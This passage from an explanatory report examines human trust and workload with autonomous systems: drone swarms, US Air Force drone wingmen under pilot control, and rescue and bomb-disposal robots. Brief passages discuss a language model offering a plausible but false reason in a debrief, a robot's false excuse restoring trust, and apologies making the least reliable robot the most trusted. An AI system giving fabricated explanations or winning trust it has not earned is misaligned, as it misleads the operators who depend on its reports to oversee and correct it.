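Too much explanation may do harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016) describes an experiment on convoy routes in which people rated their workload slightly lower as they saw more of an agent's reasoning, but physiological measures did not match these ratings. The fullest display included ambiguous information, which increased both effort and complacent behaviour. Barnes and colleagues report from the same research programme that short explanations reduced misuse, while superfluous information worsened performance.

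### Swarm experiments in 2026

Recent experiments support preset commands, though with smaller swarms and in simulation. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 people use a virtual sheepdog to herd 25 simulated creatures into a pen. The creatures, like birds near an airport, could not take orders. Participants either steered the sheepdog with a joystick or commanded it to circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward or stop. When given commands, the sheepdog worked out its own path from the flock's changing shape.

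In 90 seconds, people herded an average of 20 creatures into the pen with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands, at 9.7 on a 21-point scale compared with 11.9 for the joystick. Yet 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 wanted a mixture of both. One liked the commands but found the helper's turns too tight and wanted a button to adjust them. The helper always knew where every creature was, so the experiment did not test what happens when a preset command relies on bad information.

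Stepping back in after a failure seems to be stressful for people directing other swarms too. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. These signs of strain rose when subtasks failed and the volunteer had to consult the language model again, and stayed lower when the swarm completed its subtasks without help. This fits the Fort Campbell results, where trouble with the system produced the longest overload.

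Hunt and colleagues studied how changes in a swarm's size affect the people watching it. Across two online experiments, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of up to 24 drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly, they tended to rate their workload higher than if the number had stayed the same. When it rose slightly, they tended to rate their workload the same or lower. These differences faded when the number changed by eight or more, but large increases made participants less accurate.

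The researchers suggest adding robots a few at a time and using larger changes to clear the workload left over from a bigger swarm. This advice is tentative because it rests on patterns in average ratings without statistical tests, and because software could often spot a missing drone instead. A commander also cannot choose how many robots will crash or lose contact at once, so in the field the advice would apply mainly to reinforcements.

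## Fighter pilots and drone wingmen in the US Air Force

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct drones from the cockpit during combat missions, whereas the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell worked from a building and had no aircraft of their own to fly. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and can carry missiles for them. The two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026 and wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

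The Air Force has not decided how many drones each pilot will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, mentions past proposals ranging from three to eight.

### Who does what

Each drone runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy works out how to carry out an order. In AFA's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit learning to use the drones, compares mission autonomy to the pilot in the seat. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, and Collins Aerospace and Shield AI have supplied competing programs. Common technical standards let the Air Force swap one program for the other.

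Operators on the ground can direct a drone for a whole flight. A fighter pilot can also direct it by choosing orders on a tablet, a role the Air Force calls the "quarterback". A data link carries each order, such as a patrol, to the mission autonomy software, which flies the drone. The link also brings back reports so the pilot can check that the drone is doing what the pilot intended.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and the drone then carries out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". A person must therefore authorize firing (in the loop) but only supervises most of the flying (on the loop). This promises more human control over firing than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires, but the degree of control depends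 on the parameters. Permission to fire at one identified aircraft delegates much less than permission to fire at anything that meets certain criteria in the next ten minutes.

Control of a drone will also pass between people. Jensen expects that no single operator will manage a CCA throughout its day and that dozens of people may interact with it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of transfers leave somebody mistaken about who is directing the drone or what its current orders are. The chance of at least one such mistake in 24 transfers is then 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. A mistake of this kind contributed to the Patriot shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

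### What the flight tests have shown

The Air Force chose the F-22 as the first fighter to control CCAs. Before the new drones were ready, F-22 pilots practised with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone.

| Test | Who gave the orders | What the software did | What was simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-20, October 2025 | F-22 pilot | Flew a mock mission | The mission; the drone was a stand-in |
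| MQ-20, February 2026 | F-22 pilot | Manoeuvred, changed route, patrolled and responded to an airborne threat | The drone was again a stand-in |
| YFQ-42A, February 2026 | Ground operator | Carried out commands for over four hours | No fighter pilot in control |
| YFQ-44A, February 2026 | Test team | Ran the same tasks with two companies' mission autonomy | No fighter pilot in control |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Human operator, who decided to fire | Carried out the firing sequence | The target |
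| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | F-22 pilot | Manoeuvred and carried out combat tasks | The combat |

General Atomics paid for the first test, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* describes it as mainly a check that the two aircraft could communicate reliably. In the February test, the drone also acted on tactical orders. Helfrich said the Air Force had by then demonstrated the exact control equipment it would field. These tests show that the link and the tablet can work in the air, but they reveal little about how a CCA would behave, since the MQ-20 is a different aircraft.

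The two prototypes then flew with mission autonomy but without a fighter pilot in charge. The YFQ-42A flew for four hours under a ground operator (Military Times, 2026). In the YFQ-44A's test, flight autonomy took the drone to the test area, Shield AI's program ran a series of tasks, and Anduril's own program repeated them on the same flight (Aerospace America, 2026). This was good evidence that the Air Force can change suppliers easily. But two drones of the same type may therefore behave differently, and a pilot who has learned the limits of one program cannot assume that the other has the same limits.

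In July the YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a digital target, which exists only as data, and the YFQ-42A did the same in November. The shots tested the steps from the operator's decision to the missile's release, but they could not test whether an operator would identify a target correctly, because the testers had decided in advance what the target was. In combat, a pilot might have to approve a shot at an aircraft that only the drone has detected. The pilot might have no independent evidence, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The pilot's approval is a strong check only if some of the evidence comes from a source other than the drone, such as the fighter's own radar.

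*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that fighters flew alongside both prototypes that summer but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a YFQ-44A, which carried them out. This was the first test in which a fighter pilot directed one of the new drones in flight. It involved a single drone and simulated combat, so it does not show whether a pilot could direct several drones while under attack.

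*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November CCAs running Shield AI's software flew in formation and practised attacks beyond visual range. Drones that can keep formation by themselves should need fewer orders, but the pilot still has to notice when one goes wrong.

The most direct study of that problem used two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins. It paired them with an F-15E and an F-16 in a simulated long-range fight at Eglin Air Force Base to measure the pilots' workload and awareness. Major Trent McMullen told Aerospace America's panel that the study had produced recommendations on how a cockpit should display a drone's status and planned actions. He also said that connecting the AI to old hardware and data links had been harder than creating the AI.

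The next step is Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s left Nevada for it at the start of December 2026 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). The drones are due to join older and newer fighters in a combined practice attack, which should test coordination better than a flight with one partner. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss its desired outcomes before the exercise and would release limited details afterwards. Without a stated goal, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the exercise succeeded, though withholding the goal may be sensible for security.

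### What officials say trust requires

Trust was already a central concern in 2022, when the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, published a report by former F-16 pilot Heather Penney. Losey (2022) covered it for Defense News in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*. Penney wanted the Air Force to involve operators during development so they would understand how the drones behave. She also called for autonomy that pilots could depend on, assured control in fast-changing combat and a manageable workload.

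By 2026, officials mainly emphasized repetition as the way to build trust. Brigadier General David Epperson, on the same panel as Jensen, said that trust comes from "sets and reps", not from a single event. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall also recommended simulations and exercises, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026).

Helfrich said that when pilots first tried the control software in simulation, they wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the drone perform a task hundreds of times, they asked to see less and gave it broad "plays". Helfrich presented this as the growth in trust he had hoped for.

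It could also be the start of complacency, as in Tempe. Hundreds of successful runs are evidence only for the situations in the simulator. Helfrich said the first flights had matched the simulations, although his team was still learning to account for wind. Researchers could test whether the pilots' trust is calibrated by planting occasional failures in the simulator and counting how many the pilots catch with the reduced display.

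Frequent software changes make repetition less useful. Jensen would like pilots to report a fault after a flight and get corrected software the next morning. A quick correction is better than flying with a known fault, but it may also change behaviour that pilots had learned to expect. The X-62A team faced the same problem when it flew new versions overnight. Pilots also need to know what the engineers changed, because that determines how much of the old evidence still applies.

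In September 2026, *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators were comfortable with AI agents. At that month's Air Force conference, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations in Jensen's unit, said that small exercises are where "you get the intangibles like trust". He expected those lessons to be as valuable as finding out whether the radio works.

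Others at the conference wanted to delegate more. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief at the weapons maker Epirus, expected people to start in the loop and eventually end up outside it. He was discussing defence against drone swarms, where operators may have only seconds to decide, and his company sells weapons for that job. His argument applies poorly to CCAs, because the pilots directing them will often have longer to decide and may be looking at friendly aircraft.

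Crews who never control a CCA also have to trust it. Jensen gave the example of a 150-aircraft mission in which every crew must believe the drones will stay in their assigned airspace. These crews are closer to bystanders than supervisors. They cannot correct a drone's course, and few will have practised with one. A tested limit on where it can fly therefore matters more to them than a good tablet.

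### The pilot's workload

Michael Atwood of General Atomics tried controlling a drone by tablet from a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" at the same time, according to TWZ. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said the tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting but may not be the final design. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned that the Air Force might overwhelm people with data once it had connected everything, Trevithick reports.

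Cropsey and Jensen both want controls as simple as a smartphone's, and Jensen suggested that pilots should not need a manual for the tablet. That is a reasonable goal for the controls but would be a bad one for the drone itself, because a simple display cannot teach a pilot where the software fails.

Jensen acknowledged that managing the drones is currently a heavy mental burden, but expects it to shrink as autonomy improves. Better software should need fewer orders, but the pilot's total burden also depends on how hard it is to work out what the software is doing, especially after being busy elsewhere.

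### Learning to use the drones

Jensen's squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, must work out how to use CCAs before the first production aircraft arrive. It began with a drone pilot, Jensen, and an F-35 pilot. Military programmes usually bring in operators after most of the engineering is finished, but this unit works with the software companies almost daily and reports what it wants changed.

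In April 2026 the U.S. Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A prototype drone at Edwards Air Force Base from start to finish. The Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that no engineer or test pilot controlled the aircraft. A later exercise at Creech Air Force Base put the drone alongside crewed fighters, as AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) reports. An Anduril engineer told Aerospace America's panel that, during work with the unit, maintainers and operators had learned their jobs within a week. The unit is working out what kinds of people future "autonomous fighter squadrons" will need.

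Early involvement lets operators find bad assumptions while they are still easy to fix. It also makes the unit's members unrepresentative judges of the drones, like the test pilots who trusted Auto GCAS before squadron pilots did. Ordinary F-22 pilots may take longer to trust the drones as much, and some of their doubts may be justified.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring drone efforts scattered across all the armed services under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if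 legislation does not come.

The plan includes new career fields in robotics, which could help with trust by keeping people in the work long enough to learn the machines' limits. Hawley complained that Patriot soldiers moved to other posts before they became proficient. But the command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable systems quickly, and its leaders will be under pressure to field them. It is not yet clear how much authority the command would have over CCAs or who would test whether operators rely on them correctly.

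### A team, or a supervised tool?

If a team is loosely defined as members who depend on each other and serve the same mission, an F-22 pilot and a CCA would count as one, since the pilot depends on the drone for extra missiles and the drone depends on the pilot for orders. But a pilot and a guided missile would also count, so the definition is not much help in deciding what makes a team.

*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, gives a more demanding account that starts from interdependence, the ways in which team members rely on one another. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, such as a CCA's need for a person to authorise it before it can fire. Other reliance is optional. For example, a drone could complete a patrol alone but would do it better with a warning from the pilot. To manage both kinds, each member has to be observable (others can see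 its relevant state and intentions), predictable (others can plan around what it will do) and directable (others can influence what it does).

The requirements apply in both directions, and the Air Force's arrangement meets them much better in one than in the other:

| Requirement | The drone, for the pilot | The pilot, for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The tablet shows whether it is following an order; its reasons are harder to get | It receives orders, with little sign that it tracks the pilot's workload or attention |
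| Predictable | Early flights matched simulations, but software updates may change its behaviour | It can act on a plan agreed before take-off, but may not anticipate a change of mind |
| Directable | It accepts high-level orders and needs permission to fire | In the XQ-58 tests, AI agents had to ask permission before simulated shots |

The drone's reasons are the weakest part of the first column. After a mission, pilots question one another until they find out whether a mistake came from perception, judgement or execution. Jensen wants to question a CCA in the same way through a large language model. At present, he said, software engineers have to search through code, which would not work in a debrief.

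A language model could make the answers much easier to understand, but it might also give a plausible reason that was not the real one. Helfrich's team is working out which commands and parts of the software's logic it can extract for the debrief. Explanations based on those records would be safer because an engineer could check them.

The arrangement is closer to supervision than to teamwork. The pilot sets the goals, checks progress and can change the orders, while the drone does little for the pilot without being asked. One exception is that the drone requests permission to fire, but an approval button on an ordinary weapon would do much the same.

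In an earlier experiment with a simulated block-moving task, Johnson and colleagues found that a more autonomous partner reduced people's work but was harder for them to follow. This is a reason to doubt Jensen's hope that better autonomy will by itself reduce the pilot's burden. The drone may also have to give the pilot the right information at the right time.

### The dispute over "teammates"

Some researchers object to calling any machine a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack qualities people expect in a teammate, such as a shared understanding of the work, and that designers would do better to build robots that complement people. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to think of computers as powerful tools. He argues that the teammate metaphor can lead designers to imitate people instead of using what machines do better, and that it blurs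 human responsibility. Clear human responsibility matters with armed drones because a drone can't be punished for a wrongful shot.

Researchers who defend calling machines "teammates" argue that teammates do not have to be alike. A search dog can belong to a rescue team without understanding the mission as its handler does. They say the term reminds designers that a machine must do its task well and also let the rest of the team know what it is doing and what it will do next.

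Air Force officers have found comparing drones with human pilots both useful and misleading. Jensen's unit treats mission autonomy like a student pilot, who has to stay in the right airspace and avoid other aircraft before moving on to harder work, and this gives the unit a sensible order for its tests. Epperson, however, warned against imagining a normal formation with drones in place of three of the pilots, because doing so could stop the Air Force from finding better tactics. The student comparison is also misleading about errors, because a software fault, unlike one student's bad habit, can affect every drone with the same program on the same day.

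Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers tested a machine as a crew member in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018). Three-member teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. One member piloted it, another planned the route and the third took the photographs. They coordinated by typed messages. The pilot was a computer program in ten teams, an inexperienced person in another ten, and an experimenter who knew the job well in the remaining ten.

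Teams with the synthetic pilot matched teams with a novice human pilot on overall mission score but processed individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter as pilot did better than both on the other measures. The researchers concluded that such a program could become a full teammate but needed to work better with its teammates. Other analyses of the same teams found that those with the synthetic pilot shared less information and coordinated more rigidly.

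Both sides can cite this result. A program filled a position in a crew, and its human partners completed missions with it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot be teammates at all. But the program was weak at telling others what they needed before they asked, which is the part of the job that distinguishes a teammate from a tool. The experimenter's success also suggests that good coordination mattered more than having a human pilot, since the novices were human too.

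The study had only ten teams of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate difference in mission scores. A novice is also a low standard for a fighter pilot's wingman. The synthetic pilot predates modern language models, which are much better at conversation, so a new version might do considerably better. A useful test for a CCA would be whether it can warn a busy pilot, without being asked, that it can no longer carry out an order, early enough for the pilot to change the plan.

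## Ground robots in fire, rescue and bomb disposal teams

A firefighter may first encounter a rescue robot at the disaster itself, whereas an Air Force pilot can practise with a drone for months. *Search and Rescue Robotics* (Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues), a handbook chapter covering events up to 2006, notes that a bomb squad may go out several times a month and a rescue team only a few times a year. Bomb disposal crews can therefore learn a robot's limits through use, while rescue teams often have to judge one from a short briefing, its appearance and the reputation of whoever brought it.

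### Who drives, who looks and who commands

Rescuers first used robots in an urban search at the World Trade Center in September 2001. According to *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004), the small robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, whereas a camera on a pole reached about two metres. The robots found no survivors but many sets of remains. People steered all the robots by remote control.

One robot can need several people to run it. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues describe an operator who drives, a tether manager who handles the cable, and often another team member who helps interpret the video. An incident commander's staff, rather than the robot's team, plan the rescue operation, and another team has to confirm any sign of a survivor before digging begins.

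Murphy and colleagues estimated that each robot needs two or three people. Field studies suggested that one person could not both drive a ground robot and search with it, contrary to what designers had assumed. *Up from the Rubble*, which draws on three disasters and nine realistic exercises, reports that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one. If this refers to probability, a lone operator succeeded at most 11% of the time. It could instead refer to odds, in which case adding a partner would raise a 50% success rate to 90%. The gain is large either way, but it comes from robots that people steered by hand.

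A second person helps because the operator has too much to do through one screen. The robot's camera sits low and has a narrow view, so the operator must steer, keep track of where the robot is and look for a victim in unfamiliar images. In a study of 28 operators, Burke and colleagues found that those who talked more with their teammates about the task understood the situation better and found the victim more often. Good searchers may talk more, so this result alone doesn't show that talking helps. But rescue workers already go out in pairs, so a second operator is easier to provide than elsewhere.

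The tether manager's job exists because radio works badly under rubble. One radio-controlled robot at the World Trade Center sent back black images for 1 minute 40 seconds of a seven-minute run. Then the link failed completely and the team abandoned the robot. A cable avoids this problem but can snag, and someone has to look after it. Of the cable handling, 54% served to move a robot to a better position or to recover it afterwards, so the tether manager also helped drive the robot.

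Bomb disposal teams divide the work in a similar way. An operator drives the robot from behind cover, and a team leader decides whether the robot can deal with the device or a person has to walk up to it.

Robots can now do more of the driving themselves, but they still benefit from human help. Robin Murphy told *Uncrewed Systems* that her group had expected rescue robots to be fully autonomous, but found that people and robots had to work together because disasters differ so much. In 16 later search missions, modelled on a DARPA contest for underground robots, teams with a human operator found more objects than robots working alone. The robots drove themselves under the operator's direction for 70% of the mission time.

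### Swift trust and a three-minute silence

Rescue teams often include people who have never worked together. In 1996 Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer used the term "swift trust" for the provisional trust that lets such groups start work at once. People without a shared history rely on what they know of a teammate's occupation or organisation, on appearance, and on their own general readiness to trust.

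In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) at the University of Bristol tested how swift trust in robots survives a setback. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Fifteen of the 22 had no experience with robots. Each person played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, with the help of two small wheeled rovers, one red and one blue.

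The participant searched about 200 square metres and scanned ten printed codes with a tablet. Five codes stood for safe valves and earned one point each. The other five stood for damaged pipes and earned five points each, but only if the participant called a rover and waited ten seconds while it inspected a second code near the floor. Two experimenters secretly drove the rovers, and none of the participants interviewed afterwards had suspected it.

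For half the participants, the rovers stopped responding to calls between the third and sixth minutes. The tablet showed a warning about a possible communications problem, and after each call it showed only that the robot was unavailable. The trust scores below come from *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same experiment.

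| Average per participant | Link worked throughout | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Messages sent to the rovers | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Joint inspections with a rover | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

The difference in trust between the groups was statistically significant, but the outage group's fall from 73.3% to 60.5% was not. Part of the difference therefore came from a rise in trust in the other group.

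The lower score may have been better calibrated. The researchers used Schaefer's questionnaire, which asks what percentage of the time a robot behaves in certain ways. In an average run with the outage, the rovers answered calls for only 65% of the run. The questions cover much more than answering calls, so the score is close to 65% partly by luck. Still, people who had waited through the outage had good reason to give a lower rating.

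Reliance barely changed, as participants in both groups completed about the same number of joint inspections. This was probably because they had no other way to earn those points. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who have lost trust in a robot would avoid it if they had another way to do the job.

In interviews, some participants blamed the rovers' silence on the signal, some thought the rovers were busy with something more important, and others called them rude or selfish, although the rovers had no goals of their own. One participant assumed a technical fault at first, but after three or four unanswered calls began to question the robot's integrity, meaning its commitment to the team's goals. Another said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." A message giving the cause and likely length of the outage would have let people plan around it.

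Webb and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in how people moved. They tracked participants and rovers with ultrasound beacons and measured how closely a participant's speed matched a rover's when the two were within two metres of each other. In the outage group, people whose movements had become less synchronised with the blue rover tended to report a greater loss of trust (a correlation of 0.65 in size, p = 0.04). The link with the red rover was weaker and could easily be chance, and the group without an outage showed no clear link with either rover. Four such tests have about a 15% chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck, and each group had only ten usable tracks, so the evidence is too weak to justify letting robots infer trust from people's movements yet.

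### Raising trust or lowering the trust required

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) build on the Bristol experiment. They propose that teams should aim for trust that is good enough for the task, which they call "satisficing" trust. The amount needed changes during a mission. A team needs much more trust in a drone flying close to civilians than in a robot mapping an empty building.

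Webb and Hunt's framework covers three phases. Before the mission, the team surveys how much people trust the robot, teaches them how it makes decisions and where it may fail, and writes a plan for who controls what. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people override the robot, how closely they watch it and how near they stay to it, then compares the estimate with the level of trust the task requires. After the mission, the team replays the records to see whether the estimates were right and whether another action would have worked better. An improvised team will have to skip much of this, so Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services standardise their plans in advance.

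When trust is too low for the task, the team can raise it, for example by having the robot explain itself or complete some easier work. The team can also give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust in the robot. Webb and Hunt also account for overtrust, which the robot or a teammate can reduce with a timely warning about the robot's limits.

These options affect the risk differently. In the earlier delegation example, supervision cut a weak robot's expected loss from 20 to 7, below the 10 for a person. Giving a person more control can therefore make such a robot worth using. Persuading the commander to trust the robot more would have left the expected loss at 20, because the robot would still make the same errors.

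The automatic part of the framework is its riskiest. A person may watch a robot closely because the stakes are high rather than out of distrust. In the drone-defence experiment, for example, people stepped in more often when they had more money to lose. If the robot responds by reassuring the person, it may discourage the checks that catch its errors. Webb and Hunt present an outline and have not tested the whole system on a mission.

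### When a searching robot finds a civilian

Webb and Hunt describe a robot that must choose between its assigned task, such as watching a building, and helping a civilian evacuate. They argue that the robot should pass this choice to a human teammate, because people remain responsible for moral decisions. Their plan would specify in advance what triggers the handover and who takes control.

Suppose a robot is searching the upper floor of a smoky office building. An operator watches from outside, two firefighters are working on the floor below, and an incident commander directs everyone. The robot detects what may be a person. One possible plan, with details that go beyond the framework, would be:

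| Situation | What the robot does | Who decides | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rooms | Searches by itself | The robot, within an area the commander set | Finishes the room, then returns to the last place with a signal |
| Possible person | Stops and sends images, its location and its confidence | The operator judges whether it is a person and what they need | Marks the spot and returns to the last place with a signal to report |
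| Confirmed civilian | Waits with its light and speaker on | The commander chooses between guiding them out, sending firefighters and continuing the search | Waits one minute, then goes to report |
| Guiding the civilian out | Follows a route the operator approved | The operator can stop it or steer | Continues if the route is clear, otherwise stops and keeps its light on |

Control passes to the operator when the robot may have detected a person, whatever the current level of trust. A fall in the robot's own confidence could also trigger the handover, and the operator can take control at any time. The operator decides how the robot moves, but the commander decides its task, because only the commander knows where the other crews are and who else needs help. After the civilian is out, the operator has to return control explicitly and check that the robot has resumed the right task.

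A sensitive trigger makes the robot stop more often, which slows the search. If the robot stops for 20 possible people and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, the stops take ten minutes. A stricter trigger would save time but might miss somebody lying under a desk. The team has to set the sensitivity before the mission, when nobody is under time pressure.

The last column is the hardest to write, and Webb and Hunt give no explicit rule for it. A robot that stays with a trapped person may comfort them, but if it cannot send a message, nobody learns where they are. If it leaves to report, it may seem to be abandoning them. Leaving is usually better if the robot cannot free the person and rescuers don't yet know about them. If the commander has already sent firefighters, the robot should stay. An operator would therefore have to change the rule in the third row as soon as the firefighters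 set out, but cannot do so after the link has failed.

### Apologies and explanations

A robot might refuse a firefighter's call for help. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation in a computer game with 38 people. Each player put out fires with a robot's help and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 at nine points. Halfway through, the robot refused a call because it was helping someone evacuate, which the players could not see. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and told the other half why. It became available again after 30 seconds.

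| Average trust rating | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely in the group that heard it. The difference at the end was statistically significant. The game lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiment covered only part of that time as recovery.

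A longer questionnaire gives less support for explanation. Overall trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 in the group without a reason and by 5.8 in the group with one. The two falls are nearly the same size, but the researchers count the result in favour of explanation because only the first was statistically significant. However, ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose after an explanation and fell without one, which fits the doubts people had voiced about the silent rovers.

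That robot had made a defensible choice, which *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues) distinguishes from an error of assessment, such as failing to detect a threat. An earlier experiment, *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), studied an error. Sixty-six people, mostly students, crossed hostile ground in a shooting game with advice from a virtual robot. The robot reported no enemies, and then one appeared.

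The robot sent every player a message saying that its advice had been wrong. Some players' messages also said that it was really sorry, some explained the error (the enemy had carried an ally's weapon), some did both and the rest did neither. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and rose to 4.44 after the message. The rise was clear only in the group that received both regret and an explanation. It was borderline with regret alone (p = 0.056) and not significant in the other two groups.

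The wording had small effects. Kox and colleagues measured them with partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for once the variation due to other effects is set aside. It was 0.46 for the change in trust over time, 0.06 for the part of that change that depended on regret, and 0.05 for the part that depended on the combination of regret and explanation.

Even these small effects are doubtful. Before the robot apologised, the group that would receive both regret and an explanation had already lost more trust than the groups that would receive only one of them. This difference was probably chance, since all the players had seen the same thing up to then, and a group that scores unusually low by chance tends to rise again anyway. The group that received neither regret nor an explanation ended with higher trust than the group that received both.

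The apologies also made no detectable difference to whether people said they would take the robot's next advice. Average willingness fell from 6.09 before the error was revealed to 4.43 after the message. (The paper describes a six-point scale, so either that description or the first figure must be wrong.) The researchers measured trust only once after the apology, so the study can't show how long any benefit lasted.

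Attempts to repair trust probably stop helping after repeated errors. Kalluri summarises an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which a robot made three errors. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore its trustworthiness fully.

### Repairing trust the robot has not earned

An apology can raise trust in a robot without making the robot more reliable. In Kalluri's simulation, trust-repair mechanisms stayed active throughout and kept losses of trust from building up, and the least reliable robot ended up the most trusted. Kox and colleagues cite an earlier finding that apologies worked only if they came when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot. A faulty evacuation robot that apologises at that moment may persuade people to follow it in the wrong direction.

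An apology after an error does not show that a robot is reliable. If a robot completes 29 trials without an error and fails on the thirtieth, it has to complete another 16 in a row before the upper bound on its error rate is back below 10%.

An accurate explanation can be useful. The players who learned that the robot had misjudged an enemy with an ally's weapon knew when to doubt it in future, and some told the researchers that the explanation had made them more suspicious. Kox and colleagues treat this suspicion as a possible reason why explanation alone failed to restore trust, but for those players it may have been the right response. Regret seemed to work better than explanation, which is a bad sign for trust repair because regret carries no information about the robot's competence.

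The objection is weaker when the robot was right to stop. Losing trust in a robot because it helped an evacuee would be undertrust, and a team in a burning building cannot replace the robot halfway through. But players in the firefighting game had no way to check the robot's reason, so a false excuse in the same words would presumably have restored just as much trust. A robot that sends a picture of the evacuee with its refusal would give the firefighter some evidence, and a commander who can see the robot's position could confirm it.

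Teams should therefore judge an attempt to repair trust by whether people afterwards rely on the robot where it works and check it where it doesn't, which neither experiment measured. When nobody knows why the robot made an error, giving a person more control is safer than an apology because it reduces the harm from the next error.

### Attachment to bomb disposal robots

People who work with a robot for months can also develop feelings about it that have little to do with its reliability. For her doctoral research at the University of Washington, published in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 22 men and one woman who worked in US military bomb disposal. They described their robots as tools, but many had named them, often after a celebrity, wife or girlfriend, and some painted the name on the side. When an explosion destroyed a robot, they were angry at losing expensive equipment, and some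 also felt sad. Some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves.

The operators told Carpenter that the chance of losing the robot did not affect their decision to send it into danger. That is plausible, because the alternative was usually to send a person. Under the delegation rule, attachment counts against using the robot, but it would have to outweigh a colleague's life to reverse the choice. The unit that awarded its robot Purple Hearts had presumably kept sending it into danger after it was damaged.

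But people are poor judges of what influences their decisions, and a soldier may be reluctant to admit hesitating over a machine. Carpenter herself worried that attachment could affect battlefield outcomes, and two anecdotes support her concern. Joel Garreau reported in *The Washington Post* in 2007 that an Army colonel had stopped a test in which a many-legged robot cleared mines by stepping on them, because the sight of it dragging itself along on its last leg seemed inhumane. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) describes a bomb disposal soldier in Iraq who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot.

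The soldier may have had practical reasons, since his team needed the robot. Still, the anecdote suggests that attachment could affect whether people take risks to recover a robot. It is unlikely to change the decision to send a robot instead of a person. Researchers could compare how much danger crews accept to recover a robot they have named with how much they accept for an identical new one.

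## The US directive on human judgement over autonomous weapons

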